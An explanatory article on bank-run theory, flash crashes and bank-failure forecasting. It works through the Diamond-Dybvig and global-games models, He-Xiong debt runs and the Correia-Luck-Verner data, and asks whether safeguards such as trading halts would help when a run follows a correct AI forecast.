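# Bank-run models, flash-crash detection and market crashes set off by a correct AI forecast

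## What are bank runs, flash crashes and crashes set off by a forecast?

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money from a bank at about the same time, because they expect the bank to fail or expect other depositors to get out before them. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank in California in March 2023. A flash crash is a large, fast fall in the price of an asset, such as a share or currency, that exceeds any change in what the asset is worth and mostly reverses soon after. The best-known one happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Regulators and banks have responded with circuit breakers, or trading halts, which pause trading when prices reach a set limit, and suspensions of withdrawals, which stop a bank or fund paying out after a set share of the money has gone.

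Designers built most of these safeguards for outside shocks, such as a huge sell order, a typing error or a false rumour. A forecast-triggered crash starts instead when people or programs act on an accurate forecast, with no other event that day to move prices or prompt withdrawals.

### Deposits and loans

Most customers keep their money in demand deposits, which they can withdraw in full at any time. The bank lends most of that money out for years, as mortgages or business loans. Economists call this a maturity mismatch, and it is useful because people do not know when they will need cash. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, treats deposits as a kind of insurance, in which customers share the risk of having to sell a long-term investment early and at a loss. A bank with thousands of customers knows roughly how many will want cash in a given week, but not which ones.

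The loans are illiquid, meaning the bank cannot sell them quickly without a large loss in price. Their fundamental value is what the borrowers' future payments are worth, regardless of who is buying or selling today. Diamond calls an asset illiquid when selling it now brings in less than the present value of its later payoff.

A bank can get into trouble by becoming insolvent or illiquid. It is insolvent if the fundamental value of its assets is less than what it owes. It is illiquid if it cannot raise cash fast enough to meet withdrawals, even though its assets would cover its debts if it held them to maturity. Illiquidity can turn into insolvency, because a bank that sells loans for less than they are worth to raise cash loses money.

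A bank with only two depositors shows how this can go wrong. Anna and Ben each deposit £100. The bank lends the £200 to a builder, who will repay £240 in a year. If the bank has to sell the loan today, buyers will pay only £120 for it. Anna and Ben can each withdraw £100 now, or wait a year and share whatever the bank has left.

| | Ben waits | Ben withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna waits** | Anna £120, Ben £120 | Anna £40, Ben £100 |
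| **Anna withdraws** | Anna £100, Ben £40 | Anna £60, Ben £60 |

To pay one depositor £100, the bank must sell five-sixths of the loan. The remaining sixth pays £40 next year, which is all the other depositor gets. If both withdraw, the bank has only £120 to pay out. The first to withdraw gets £100 and the other gets £20, so if each has an even chance of being first, each gets £60 on average.

If Anna thinks Ben will wait, she does better by waiting too (£120 against £100). If she thinks he will withdraw, she does better by withdrawing (£60 against £40). With these payoffs, she does better on average by withdrawing if she thinks the chance that he will withdraw is above one half. This is an example of strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more worthwhile for one person when more others take it. If both withdraw, each ends up £60 worse off than if both had waited, even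 though each made the best choice given what the other did. Economists call this a coordination failure. Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren’t madness* explains that a panic may be rational for each person in it even when it is irrational for the group.

The risk of a run comes from the loss on selling the loan early. If the loan fetched its full £240 today, Ben's withdrawal would leave £140 for Anna and she would have no reason to hurry.

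So far nobody has had bad news about the builder. If he will repay only £190, the bank is insolvent, because it owes depositors £200 on demand. Each depositor then does better by withdrawing, whatever the other does. If the other waits, a depositor gets £100 by withdrawing and £95 by waiting. If the other withdraws, the amounts are £60 and about £32.

The same mismatch exists outside banking. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2019) warned about investment funds that let customers cash out daily while holding assets that take weeks to sell in an orderly way. Customers of such a fund have a reason to withdraw when they expect others to.

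### Order books and market makers

Stock exchanges and many other electronic markets keep an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are willing to trade. *The resilience of financial market liquidity* (Anderson, Webber and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes limit orders from market orders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, which stays in the book until someone accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best price in the book.

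Suppose a share's order book holds limit orders to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00, 1,000 at £9.90 and 1,000 at £9.50. A market order to sell 2,500 shares uses up the two best buy orders and half of the third, and the price drops 5%, from £10.00 to £9.50, although nothing about the company has changed. Traders call it an order-flow imbalance when sellers initiate far more volume than buyers, or the reverse. How far the price moves depends on how many limit orders are waiting.

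Many of those limit orders come from market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between their two prices. They risk a loss because the price may fall while they are holding shares. Some older exchanges required certain firms to act as market makers. In order-book markets, as Kozhan, Raman and Yadav point out, firms do so voluntarily and are free to stop.

High-frequency traders now do much of this work. These firms use computers to trade their own money far faster than traditional investors can, and they usually hold a position for minutes or less. Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2015 that such firms might account for two thirds to three quarters of trading in exchange-traded shares. The Bank of England put their share at about 53% of trading in futures on the FTSE 100, London's main share index, but about 1% of trading in British government bonds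 themselves. On average they make trading cheaper. But they have little capital, and Anderson and colleagues say it is reasonable to expect market makers of this kind to pull back in a fast-moving market to avoid building up large holdings by accident.

A market maker thinking of pulling back has a problem much like Anna's. If ten firms keep buying during a wave of selling, each takes a tenth of it and can hope to pass the shares on soon. If nine of them cancel their orders, the tenth takes everything and has hardly anyone to sell to. The more firms leave, the stronger the reason for the rest to leave. *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2016) gives some evidence, from Toronto Stock Exchange records, that market makers do scale back in unison when conditions turn against them. Volatility alone does not seem to drive them off, though,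 since in the same data they took part more, and earned more, when a share was more volatile.

Ordinary investors can run on a market too. *Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2002) models investors who worry that they may have to sell tomorrow, after everyone else has sold and the market makers already hold more than they want. Suppose a share is worth £100 and selling in today's rush brings £90 on average. An investor who waits has, say, a 30% chance of having to sell tomorrow at £60 and a 70% chance of holding on for the full £100, which averages £88. So the investor sells today, before needing the cash, and so does everyone who reasons the same way. The argument only holds if sellers cannot be sure of their place in the queue, as when an exchange reopens and fills all its waiting orders at one price. A seller who knew that everyone else had already sold would do better to wait.

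In *Liquidity Black Holes*, Morris and Shin (2004) reach a similar result for short-term traders who must sell when their losses hit a limit. Near that limit, each trader's sale gives the others more reason to sell.

A falling share price can attract buyers once it drops below what the share is worth, whereas staying in a bank only gets worse as other depositors leave. In *Fragility of Financial Markets*, Goldstein, Huang and Yang (2025) describe how complementarities among investors are opposed by price changes that make people less keen to copy the crowd. In Bernardo and Welch's account, investors who do not need cash eventually buy, profit from doing so, and end the run. That helps to explain why a flash crash can reverse in minutes.

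### Flash crash or repricing?

The Bank of England uses the term "flash episodes" for "large and rapid changes in the price of an asset" that economic fundamentals explain only partly or not at all, and says the price typically reverses soon afterwards. *V-shapes* (Flora and Renò, 2022) quotes this as a definition of a flash crash. The Bank listed eleven such episodes between 2010 and 2019, and in each the price took between 1 and 20 minutes to reach its extreme. In a flash episode the price can rise as well as fall. On 3 January 2019 the Japanese yen rose about 4% against the dollar in a few minutes, then fell back within a few more minutes.

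A repricing is a fall that lasts, because fundamental value has dropped or because people have learned more about it. Flora and Renò compare how three idealised markets respond to the same bad news. In a perfectly efficient market, the price jumps to its new level and stays there. In a slightly slower market, it falls to that level gradually. In the third, it falls past the new level and then climbs back, tracing the V of a flash crash. Volatility, the usual measure of distress, can rise sharply in all three, so it cannot be used to distinguish a flash crash from a repricing.

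They therefore look for a steep fall in the price trend that switches abruptly into a steep rise. Their test flags 6 May 2010, when a huge sale in the futures market set off a crash without any news about the companies concerned. It does not flag the collapse and recovery of American shares in the first wave of Covid-19, although a chart of that period looks like a V. They conclude that prices were taking in real information as it came, but that result depends on their statistical model of an efficient price. The definition also requires a rebound, which has not happened yet when a regulator has to decide during the fall whether to stop trading.

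Traders face the same difficulty. Research summarised in City St George's' *Tantrums in the fog* finds that potential buyers struggle when they cannot tell whether others are selling because they have changed their view or because they are mechanically rebalancing.

Some flash episodes also reflect a real change in value. On 15 January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the value of the franc against the euro, and the franc moved at least 30% in twenty minutes. The Bank of England includes this move in its list of flash episodes.

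### When the forecast is right

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech that AI trading agents, programs that trade on their own, could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank is studying the problem with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a body that serves central banks. One option is a circuit breaker or kill switch. It would limit or stop trading if a malfunctioning AI model brought the market down, according to a Hong Kong press report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026).

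A correct AI forecast could also set off a run. Suppose a model reads a bank's accounts and correctly predicts that the loans will not be repaid in full, and its users withdraw their money. Would the warning signals and halts designed for errors and rumours detect this run, and would they help?

A pause in trading may help less after a correct forecast than after a false rumour or a mistaken order. A rumour or mistaken order does not change the fundamental value, and a pause gives buyers time to notice this. When the forecast is correct, part of the fall is justified and will not reverse, and a pause gives more people time to read the forecast.

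The fall can still go too far. In the two-depositor bank, a correct forecast that the builder will repay £190 instead of £240 justifies a loss of £50. If Anna and Ben both run, the bank has to sell the loan for £120, so the run adds a further loss of £70. A safeguard would ideally prevent the £70 loss while still allowing the £50 loss.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true only because people believe it. Suppose the builder will repay the full £240. A prediction that the bank will fail this week is then wrong if nobody believes it, but comes true if Anna and Ben both do. If the builder will instead repay £190, a prediction of that repayment is true whether or not anyone hears it.

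A forecast can also be accurate without being public. A private signal is information that one person has, while a public signal is information that everyone has and knows everyone else has. Diamond argues that a run on a bank nobody was worried about needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect other readers to act on it. If one customer of a large bank keeps an accurate forecast to herself, the bank will usually lose only her deposit.

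How much publicity matters depends on how bad the news is. If the forecast is £190, Anna withdraws whatever she thinks Ben knows. Now suppose a correct forecast of £210. The bank is still solvent, and each depositor would get £105 if both waited. But Anna now does better to withdraw if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that Ben will. Previously the chance had to be more than one in two. If only she has the forecast, she may well think he is unlikely to withdraw. If it is on the front page, she knows that he has read it and is making the same calculation about her.

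AI models make possible a forecast that falls between private and public. Thousands of depositors or trading firms may each ask the same question of the same model, or of models trained on much the same data, and receive the same answer without anyone publishing it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, examined a case close to this, in which many AI agents respond to similar information. Whether such a forecast counts as private or public depends on what its users know about one another. A depositor who knows that most of the others consult the same model can treat its answer as public as soon as she reads it.

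## Why can depositors bring down a bank that could have paid them?

Anna and Ben's bank could fail even though the builder was going to repay in full. That example assumed the bank had promised cash on demand while holding a loan it could sell quickly only at a loss. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) explains why customers want this promise and why it leaves a sound bank open to a run. Most later work on runs starts from the paper's model, which earned Diamond and Dybvig a share of the 2022 Nobel prize in economics.

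### Why a bank promises more than it can raise

The model has three dates. At date 0 everybody is alike and has one unit of money to invest. The only investment turns that unit into R at date 2, where R is greater than 1, but anyone who stops at date 1 just gets the unit back. At date 1 people learn whether they are impatient or patient. Impatient people need to spend their money straight away, while patient people can wait until date 2 and can keep any money they take out early at home until then.

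Ordinary insurance is ruled out because nobody can see anyone else's type. An insurer can check whether a house has burned down, but not whether a customer really needs her savings this week. A person who invests alone therefore gets 1 if she turns out to be impatient and R if patient.

Most people would accept a little less in the good case in return for a little more in the bad one. Diamond and Dybvig prove that if people dislike risk strongly enough (relative risk aversion above 1), the best arrangement pays the impatient more than 1 and the patient less than R. A bank can offer this without knowing which depositors are impatient, by letting each one choose between a fixed sum at date 1 and an equal share of whatever is left at date 2. Patient people choose to wait as long as the later share is larger.

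Diamond works this through for 100 people who deposit $1 each, with R equal to 2 and a quarter of the depositors impatient. He measures the satisfaction a person gets from c dollars as 1 − 1/c, so each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. If λ is the impatient share, the best early payment is √R ÷ (1 − λ + λ√R), or about $1.28. The bank cashes in $32 of its investment to pay 25 people $1.28 each. The other $68 doubles to $136, and the 75 patient depositors get $1.81 each.

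People who invested alone would get slightly more on average, $1.75 against $1.68, but they would still rather use the bank because it pays 28 cents more to those who turn out to need the money early. On Diamond's measure, their satisfaction is 0.391 with the bank and 0.375 without it.

All 100 depositors have the right to withdraw $1.28 at date 1, a total of $128, but the bank can raise only $100 by cashing in everything it has. If it promised just $1, it could always pay, and nobody would have a reason to run. But the bank would then be useless, since customers could get the same $1 or $2 on their own. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit contract that is safe from runs "provides no liquidity services".

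### The two tipping points

A patient depositor at date 1 can take $1.28 or wait. If a share n of all depositors withdraws, the bank has to cash in 1.28n of every dollar it invested. The rest doubles, and the people who waited share it. Each of them gets

2 × (1 − 1.28n) ÷ (1 − n).

| Share withdrawing at date 1 | Paid to those who withdraw | Paid to those who wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.28 | $1.81 |
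| 50% | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| 75% | $1.28 | $0.32 |
| 78.1% | $1.28 | nothing |
| 100% | $1.28 to the first 78 people | nobody waits |

Suppose each unit deposited pays r₁ if withdrawn early, each unit the bank keeps invested returns R, and a share n of depositors withdraw early. Waiting and withdrawing early then pay the same when R(1 − r₁n) ÷ (1 − n) = r₁, so n = (R − r₁) ÷ (r₁(R − 1)). With R = 2 and r₁ = 1.28, this is 0.72 ÷ 1.28, or 56.25%. A patient depositor who expects more withdrawals than that does better by withdrawing too. Because 25 of the 100 depositors are impatient and will withdraw in any case, the threshold is reached when about 42% of the patient ones join them.

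The bank runs out of money when n, the share of depositors who withdraw at date 1, reaches 1/r₁, or 78.1%. It can pay 78 people in full, which costs $99.84, but not a 79th. When n is between 56.25% and 78.1%, the bank can still pay everyone who withdraws at date 1, but the depositors who wait get less than those who withdraw.

A set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody would want to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. This bank has two stable equilibria. If patient depositors expect each other to wait, only the impatient withdraw, and the bank pays everyone as planned. If they expect each other to withdraw, they all do, and the bank fails. Small worries do not start a run. Diamond points out that a patient depositor who expects 27% of depositors to withdraw still waits.

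To start a run, a public trigger therefore has to push nearly everybody's expectations past 56.25%. Diamond and Dybvig say the trigger could be almost anything that everyone sees, listing a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast" and even sunspots. Since their bank's investment is certain to pay, a correct forecast of failure would have to be self-fulfilling.

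A run makes the bank cash in an investment that would have doubled, and depositors get $1 each on average. They would have been better off investing alone, which guarantees at least $1 and pays $2 to anyone who can wait. Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will still put at least some of their wealth in the bank if they think a run is unlikely enough.

### Suspension and deposit insurance

Suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying out at date 1 once 25 people have withdrawn. Whatever anyone else does, $68 stays invested, and a patient depositor who waits gets $1.81. She therefore has no reason to withdraw early, even if others try to. No run starts, so the bank never has to turn anyone away. Diamond and Dybvig show that any limit between the impatient share and the 56.25% tipping point has the same effect, because up to that point waiting pays better than withdrawing.

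A bank's announcement that it will suspend withdrawals can prevent a run only if depositors believe it. Diamond says the difficulty is convincing those who might run that the bank will suspend at the right time.

The bank's loans also have to return enough. If the bank stops after 25 withdrawals, waiting beats taking out $1.28 early only if each dollar invested returns more than about $1.41. If depositors learn from a correct forecast that each dollar will return $1.30, waiting brings only $1.18, and every patient depositor wants to be among the first 25. The limit still protects most of the investment, but it no longer removes the reason to run.

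Finally, the bank has to know how many of its customers are impatient. Suppose the share is usually 25% but sometimes 60%. If the bank sets its limit on withdrawals below 56.25%, it will sometimes turn away people who need their money. If it sets the limit at 60%, a run becomes possible again, because patient depositors who expect 60% of customers to withdraw would rather withdraw too.

Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the share of impatient depositors is uncertain, no contract the bank can offer by itself gives the best result. The bank pays people in the order they arrive and cannot know how many will come. By Diamond's formula, the ideal early payment is $1.28 if 25 people are impatient and about $1.21 if 40 are. After paying its 25th customer, the bank still does not know which amount was right. It could pay later arrivals less, but then people with the same need would get different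 amounts. If it instead pays everyone who withdraws early the same, the patient depositors bear all the uncertainty.

A government can do better because it can tax people after they have withdrawn. In Diamond and Dybvig's version of deposit insurance, the government waits until it knows how many people have withdrawn, then taxes them and gives the money to the bank. If 40 people withdraw $1.28 each, a tax of about 7 cents each leaves them with $1.21. If more people withdraw than could be impatient, the tax rises to 28 cents and they keep $1. The bank can then pay $2 to each person who waited. A patient depositor who foresees this gains nothing by joining a run, however many others she expects to join it.

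When the government knows what share of depositors need their money early, almost any tax can back deposit insurance, because the promise to repay depositors is enough on its own to prevent the run and the government never has to collect the tax. A private insurer cannot make the same promise as cheaply because it would have to hold reserves large enough to cover a run, and Diamond notes that the insurer might itself fail in one.

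A central bank can also stop the run by buying the bank's assets for more than they would fetch at date 1. Diamond and Dybvig find that this works as well as insurance when the assets are riskless, but not when they are risky. If the central bank always rescues banks, they take more risk. If it decides case by case, depositors may doubt that it will help and run. When loans are risky, insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a bank manager can take bigger risks at the insurer's expense.

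### What decides whether a run happens?

Diamond and Dybvig describe two outcomes, but nothing in their model determines which one occurs or how likely each is. Narayanan (2026), in *Lecture 3*, quotes the economist Gary Gorton, who objected in 1988 that explaining runs by sunspots makes the model "empirically vacuous and untestable". A regulator could not use the model to identify vulnerable banks, and no one could use it to judge whether banks do more good than harm, because that depends on how often runs happen.

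Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, changed the model so that it gives the probability of a run. They made the investment risky and gave each depositor slightly different information about it.

In their version the investment pays R at date 2 with probability p(θ), and otherwise nothing. θ is the state of the economy (the fundamentals), and a higher θ makes the investment more likely to pay. At date 1 each depositor receives a private signal, which is the true θ plus a small error. For every depositor, the error is equally likely to be anything from −ε to +ε.

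A depositor with a low signal has two reasons to withdraw. She learns that the bank's loans are less likely to pay, and that other depositors have probably received low signals too and so are more likely to withdraw.

When θ is at either extreme, a patient depositor can ignore what the others do. She does better by withdrawing if θ is very low, even if every other patient depositor waits, and by waiting if θ is extremely high, even if everyone else withdraws. To ensure that waiting is always better at the top of the range, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that in the best states an investment cashed in early also pays R, so the bank cannot run out of money. They add that a rich outsider willing to buy a bank with excellent prospects could have the same effect.

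The extreme ranges can determine what depositors do between them even if they are tiny. A depositor whose signal is just above the range where withdrawing is always best knows that many others have signals inside that range and will withdraw. That makes waiting less attractive, so she withdraws too. Someone with a slightly higher signal can work this out and has the same reason to withdraw. The reasoning continues to higher signals, each indicating a stronger bank, until the loans are good enough that a depositor waits despite the withdrawals she expects.

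Goldstein and Pauzner prove that a bank has exactly one run threshold, the level of fundamentals below which patient depositors withdraw en masse. Economists use the term "global games" for models like this, in which small differences in information leave only one equilibrium.

### Calculating the run threshold

The calculation starts from a payoff-difference function, v(θ, n). It measures how much a patient depositor gains by waiting instead of withdrawing, when the state is θ and a share n of depositors withdraws. If u(c) is the satisfaction from c dollars, with u(0) = 0, then:

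- while the bank still has money (n up to 1/r₁), v(θ, n) = p(θ) × u(R(1 − r₁n) ÷ (1 − n)) − u(r₁)
- once it has run out (n above 1/r₁), v(θ, n) = −u(r₁) ÷ (r₁n)

If the bank has enough money for everyone who withdraws, withdrawing pays r₁ for certain, and waiting pays only if the investment succeeds. If the money runs out, waiting pays nothing, while each person in the queue has a 1/(r₁n) chance of arriving in time to be paid r₁.

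A depositor whose signal falls exactly on the threshold must be indifferent between waiting and withdrawing. If she preferred one, so would a depositor with a very slightly different signal, and the threshold would be somewhere else.

She does not know how many others will withdraw. The true θ could be as much as ε above her signal, in which case every other signal is above the threshold too and only the impatient leave. It could be as much as ε below, in which case everybody leaves. Between these extremes the share changes in a straight line, and every position on the line is equally likely. So she treats every value of n from λ to 1 as equally likely. When ε is very small, θ is practically the same throughout, and the threshold is the value of θ at which her average gain from waiting is zero:

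∫ v(θ, n) dn = 0, for n from λ to 1.

Solving this gives the probability of success at the threshold:

p(θ) = u(r₁) × (1 − λr₁ + ln r₁) ÷ [r₁ × ∫ u(R(1 − r₁n) ÷ (1 − n)) dn], for n from λ to 1/r₁.

Suppose R is still 2, the impatient share is still a quarter, the early payment is $1.10, and patient depositors care only about the average amount they get. At the threshold, a patient depositor who withdraws gets $1.09 on average, because there is a small chance of arriving too late. If she waits, she gets $1.37 on average if the investment succeeds. She is indifferent when the chance of success is about 80%. If she were sure that only the impatient would withdraw, waiting would pay $1.93 after a success, and she would wait at any chance of success above 57%.

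| Early payment | Patient depositors withdraw whatever others do if the chance of success is below | A run happens if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| $1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| $1.10 | 57% | 80% |
| $1.15 | 61% | 95% |
| $1.28 | 71% | any level, except in the very best states |

In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors dislike risk, which changes these figures but not their direction. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that the threshold rises with the early payment. A higher payment makes withdrawing more attractive and leaves less for those who wait, and each depositor knows that it affects everyone else the same way.

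When a bank promises early withdrawers $1.28, as in Diamond's example, a depositor who thinks every level of withdrawals is equally likely expects $1.24 from withdrawing and $0.89 from waiting, even if the investment is certain to succeed. The payment that is best when nobody runs is too high once the bank allows for the chance of a run.

The best early payment in Goldstein and Pauzner's model is therefore lower than in Diamond and Dybvig's. It is still above $1, provided there are not too many states in which the bank ought to cash in its investment early anyway. Raising the payment slightly above $1 gives people valuable insurance, and the extra runs happen only when the investment is barely worth keeping. Goldstein and Pauzner point out that deposit insurance can lead a bank to set the payment too high, because the bank does not bear the full cost of a run.

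Earlier proofs of this type assumed strategic complementarity throughout, which here would mean that each extra withdrawal always strengthens the reason to withdraw. Their proof had to work without this assumption, because in a bank run it holds only up to a point. With Diamond's numbers, a depositor who expects 78% to withdraw gains $1.28 by joining them, since she would get nothing by waiting. If she expects everyone to withdraw, she gains only $1.00 on average, because the bank may run out of money before she is paid. The reason to run is strongest when the bank is just about to fail, and it weakens as more people join the queue.

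Goldstein and Pauzner found that a weaker, one-sided complementarity is enough. As long as waiting is better, each extra withdrawal makes it less attractive, and once withdrawing becomes better, it stays better as more depositors withdraw. A depositor with a signal just below the threshold therefore has to consider some worse states, in which everybody runs, and can rule out some of the best ones, in which waiting is better. Her average gain from waiting falls below zero, so she withdraws. This argument assumes that the errors in the signals are evenly spread.

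### How a run can be both a panic and a response to bad news

With the early payment again at $1.10, a bank whose investment has a 50% chance of success loses its depositors whatever they expect one another to do. A bank with a 70% chance loses them too, but only because each fears the others will withdraw; if all the patient depositors had waited, they would have received $1.35 each on average. A bank with a 90% chance has no run.

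The run on the 70% bank is a panic, because depositors would have stayed if they had trusted one another to stay. It also depends on fundamentals, because better prospects for the bank would have kept them from leaving. Goldstein and Pauzner describe fundamentals as a device that coordinates depositors' beliefs. Sunspots could do this only if everyone happened to treat them as a sign, but depositors cannot ignore their signals of θ, because θ affects how much money they will get.

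So evidence that runs follow bad news does not rule out panic. Someone who could estimate both θ and the threshold could also correctly predict a run on a bank that would have survived if its depositors had stayed.

Narayanan concludes that central banks should lend to banks that are sound but below the run threshold, and not to banks whose loans are bad. The two are hard to tell apart during a run. In this example, the central bank would have to distinguish a 70% chance of success from a 50% chance while both banks are losing all their depositors.

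A panic can start from misread withdrawals as well as from fear of the other depositors. Goldstein and Pauzner contrast their model with a 1988 model by Chari and Jagannathan, in which some depositors know nothing about the bank and treat other people's withdrawals as bad news. If many customers happen to need cash on the same day, the uninformed depositors may wrongly conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw too. This helps make sense of Diamond's remark that a bank should have a large lobby, so that passers-by do not see a queue in the street.

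The reliability of the single threshold depends on how well the model describes what people know. If everyone had exactly the same precise information, and knew it, both equilibria would be possible again. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) accepts that global games offer a disciplined way to choose between equilibria, but objects that the assumptions are hard to measure. In an episode like March 2023, it is hard to establish who knew what, and small mistakes about this can change the predicted outcome.

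In an example from *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), two depositors each decide whether to stay or run. Staying pays θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, and θ can be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5. Once their information is similar enough, the equilibrium with more running disappears. Sharing information therefore reduces the number who run in the worst case, contrary to the usual worry that it makes runs more likely. The result requires some asymmetry in their prior beliefs or in the information they receive, so it does not show that sharing information always helps.

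### Lenders who decide on different days

The depositors in these models all choose at the same time. Many financial firms instead borrow through short-term debt, which lenders cannot reclaim until it falls due. The firms usually spread out the due dates so that no single day brings a large demand for cash, but they can still suffer runs. In the second half of 2007, amid worries about American mortgages, the market for asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt, shrank by $400 billion, or about a third.

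He and Xiong (2010), in *Dynamic Debt Runs*, explain how lenders can bring down a firm that could have paid them. A lender whose loan falls due today can take the money or renew. If she renews, she cannot leave for some weeks, while other lenders' loans fall due. If enough of them leave, the firm will have to sell its assets cheaply before she can get out. She therefore renews only if the firm has a safety margin. The other lenders do the same, so each has a reason to leave before the rest.

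All lenders in this model see the same value for the firm's assets, and none has a private signal. There is still only one run threshold, because the value keeps changing and lenders decide at different times. A lender knows that later lenders will leave if the value becomes very low and stay if it becomes very high, so she can work out what to do at values in between.

In He and Xiong's main example, the debt lasts 37 days on average, the firm can survive a run for about 18 days, and a forced sale brings in 60% of the assets' value. Lenders stop renewing their loans when the assets are worth less than $1.59 for each $1 of debt. The firm is still far from insolvent at that point, but a forced sale would raise only about 95 cents per dollar of debt.

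If a forced sale brought in only 40%, a lender who expected the others to stick to $1.59 would raise her own threshold to just $1.63. But the others raise theirs too, which gives her a reason to raise hers again. He and Xiong call this a rat race, and in their example it ends at $2.38. Only four cents of the rise comes directly from the lower sale price, and the rest comes from lenders reacting to one another.

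Volatility has a similar effect. When the value of a firm's assets swings by more than about 30% a year, lenders leave even if the firm could repay all of them today after a forced sale, because the value may have fallen by the time their loans next come due. A firm this strong would not face a run if all the lenders decided once, at the same time.

The later published version, *Dynamic debt runs*, shows that when volatility is high, some common remedies can make runs worse, including keeping the firm alive for a while during a run and lengthening its debts.

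## Do real bank runs follow panic, or bad news that could have been forecast?

If runs happen the way Diamond and Dybvig describe, they can hit any bank at any time, and the bank's accounts would not help anyone predict them. If depositors run when a bank's financial condition falls below some threshold, as Goldstein and Pauzner argue, runs should mostly hit weak banks, and a forecaster with the accounts should predict them well.

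### Forecasting failures from public accounts

Correia, Luck and Verner tested this on about 37,000 American banks in *Failing Banks* (2025, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026). Their data cover national banks (those with a federal charter) from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. Of these banks, 5,120 failed, 2,887 of them before 1935. The early failures matter most here because federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and until then most depositors had good reason to run.

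Failing banks usually got into trouble slowly. From ten to three years before failure, their assets grew by 34% after inflation, mostly through lending, and then shrank. In the modern data, their bad-loan ratio rose by ten percentage points over the five years before failure.

The forecasts use only a few numbers. One is how close the bank is to insolvency, measured by retained profits as a share of shareholders' money in the older data and by net income as a share of assets in the modern data. Another is noncore funding, the expensive borrowing that banks turn to when ordinary deposits are not enough. The model also includes the bank's age and recent growth, economic growth and inflation. A bank in the worst 5% on both insolvency and noncore funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with 2.5% for the average bank in the older data and 1% in the modern data.

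Correia and colleagues score the forecasts with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that failed than to a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. For the out-of-sample scores, they fit the model to the first ten years of data, forecast what came next, then add another year and repeat, so no forecast uses later information.

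| What the model forecasts | 1863–1934, in sample | 1863–1934, out of sample | 1959–2024, in sample | 1959–2024, out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure within 1 year | 86.4% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Failure within 3 years | 79.9% | 81.0% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| Failure within 5 years | 73.9% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Failure within 1 year, with a large deposit outflow | 85.5% | 83.9% | 93.2% | 92.2% |

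These scores are high, but a bank the model flags will still probably survive the year. In the older data, a forecaster who accepts false alarms on 10% of sound banks catches 67% of failures. About 80 in every 10,000 banks failed each year, so the forecaster would catch 54 failures and raise 992 false alarms, and only about one flagged bank in twenty would fail.

The same method forecasts waves of failures. The average predicted risk across all banks explains 40% of the variation in the yearly failure rate over the whole period, and 81% since 1970. The method does worst in the Great Depression, when more banks failed between 1930 and 1933 than it predicted from their accounts. This could mean that runs or falling asset prices spread trouble from one bank to another.

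### Did the run kill the bank?

Correia and colleagues count a failure as involving a run if deposits fell by more than 7.5% between the bank's last published accounts and its closure. By that definition, 58% of national bank failures between 1880 and 1934 involved a run, compared with 16% of bank failures between 1993 and 2024. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but other cutoffs give similar results.

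The last row of the table covers these failures, which the model forecasts almost as well as failures in general. If panics had often brought down healthy banks at random, the forecasts in this row should have been much worse.

That still leaves open whether the banks were insolvent or just weak. To find out, Correia and colleagues measured how much receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks, collected from the assets. On average, receivers collected 52% of the assets' book value. *Bank Failures*, a review by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), compares the money collected with what the banks owed. The money covered 75% of the debts on average, and 72% at banks that had lost more than 7.5% of their deposits.

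Closing a bank can reduce the value of its assets, for instance because the banker who knew the borrowers has gone. If a failed bank owes $100 and the receiver collects $85, the bank was insolvent before closure if closing it destroyed no value, but solvent if closing it destroyed 20%, because the assets had then been worth about $106. Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks account for 8% of failures before deposit insurance if closure destroyed nothing, and 22% if it destroyed 20% of the bank's value. They regard both assumptions as extreme. Receivers needed a court order to sell assets and often took years to do so, so heavy losses from hurried sales are unlikely.

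The review reports that official examiners named a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 bank failures. They usually blamed bad loans, fraud or a poor local economy. Their records are patchy for the Depression, and other official classifications suggest that shortages of cash mattered more then.

The Bank of the United States, a private bank despite its name, shows how easily people can misread a run. When it failed in December 1930, it was the largest American bank ever to do so. Milton Friedman later called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had destroyed. Other economists found that it had lent heavily on property in a falling market and hidden its problems by fraud, and that examiners had known about them well before it failed.

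### Runs that banks survived

Studies of bank failures leave out the runs that banks survived. To include these runs, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Their database agreed with four hand-checked samples about 95% of the time.

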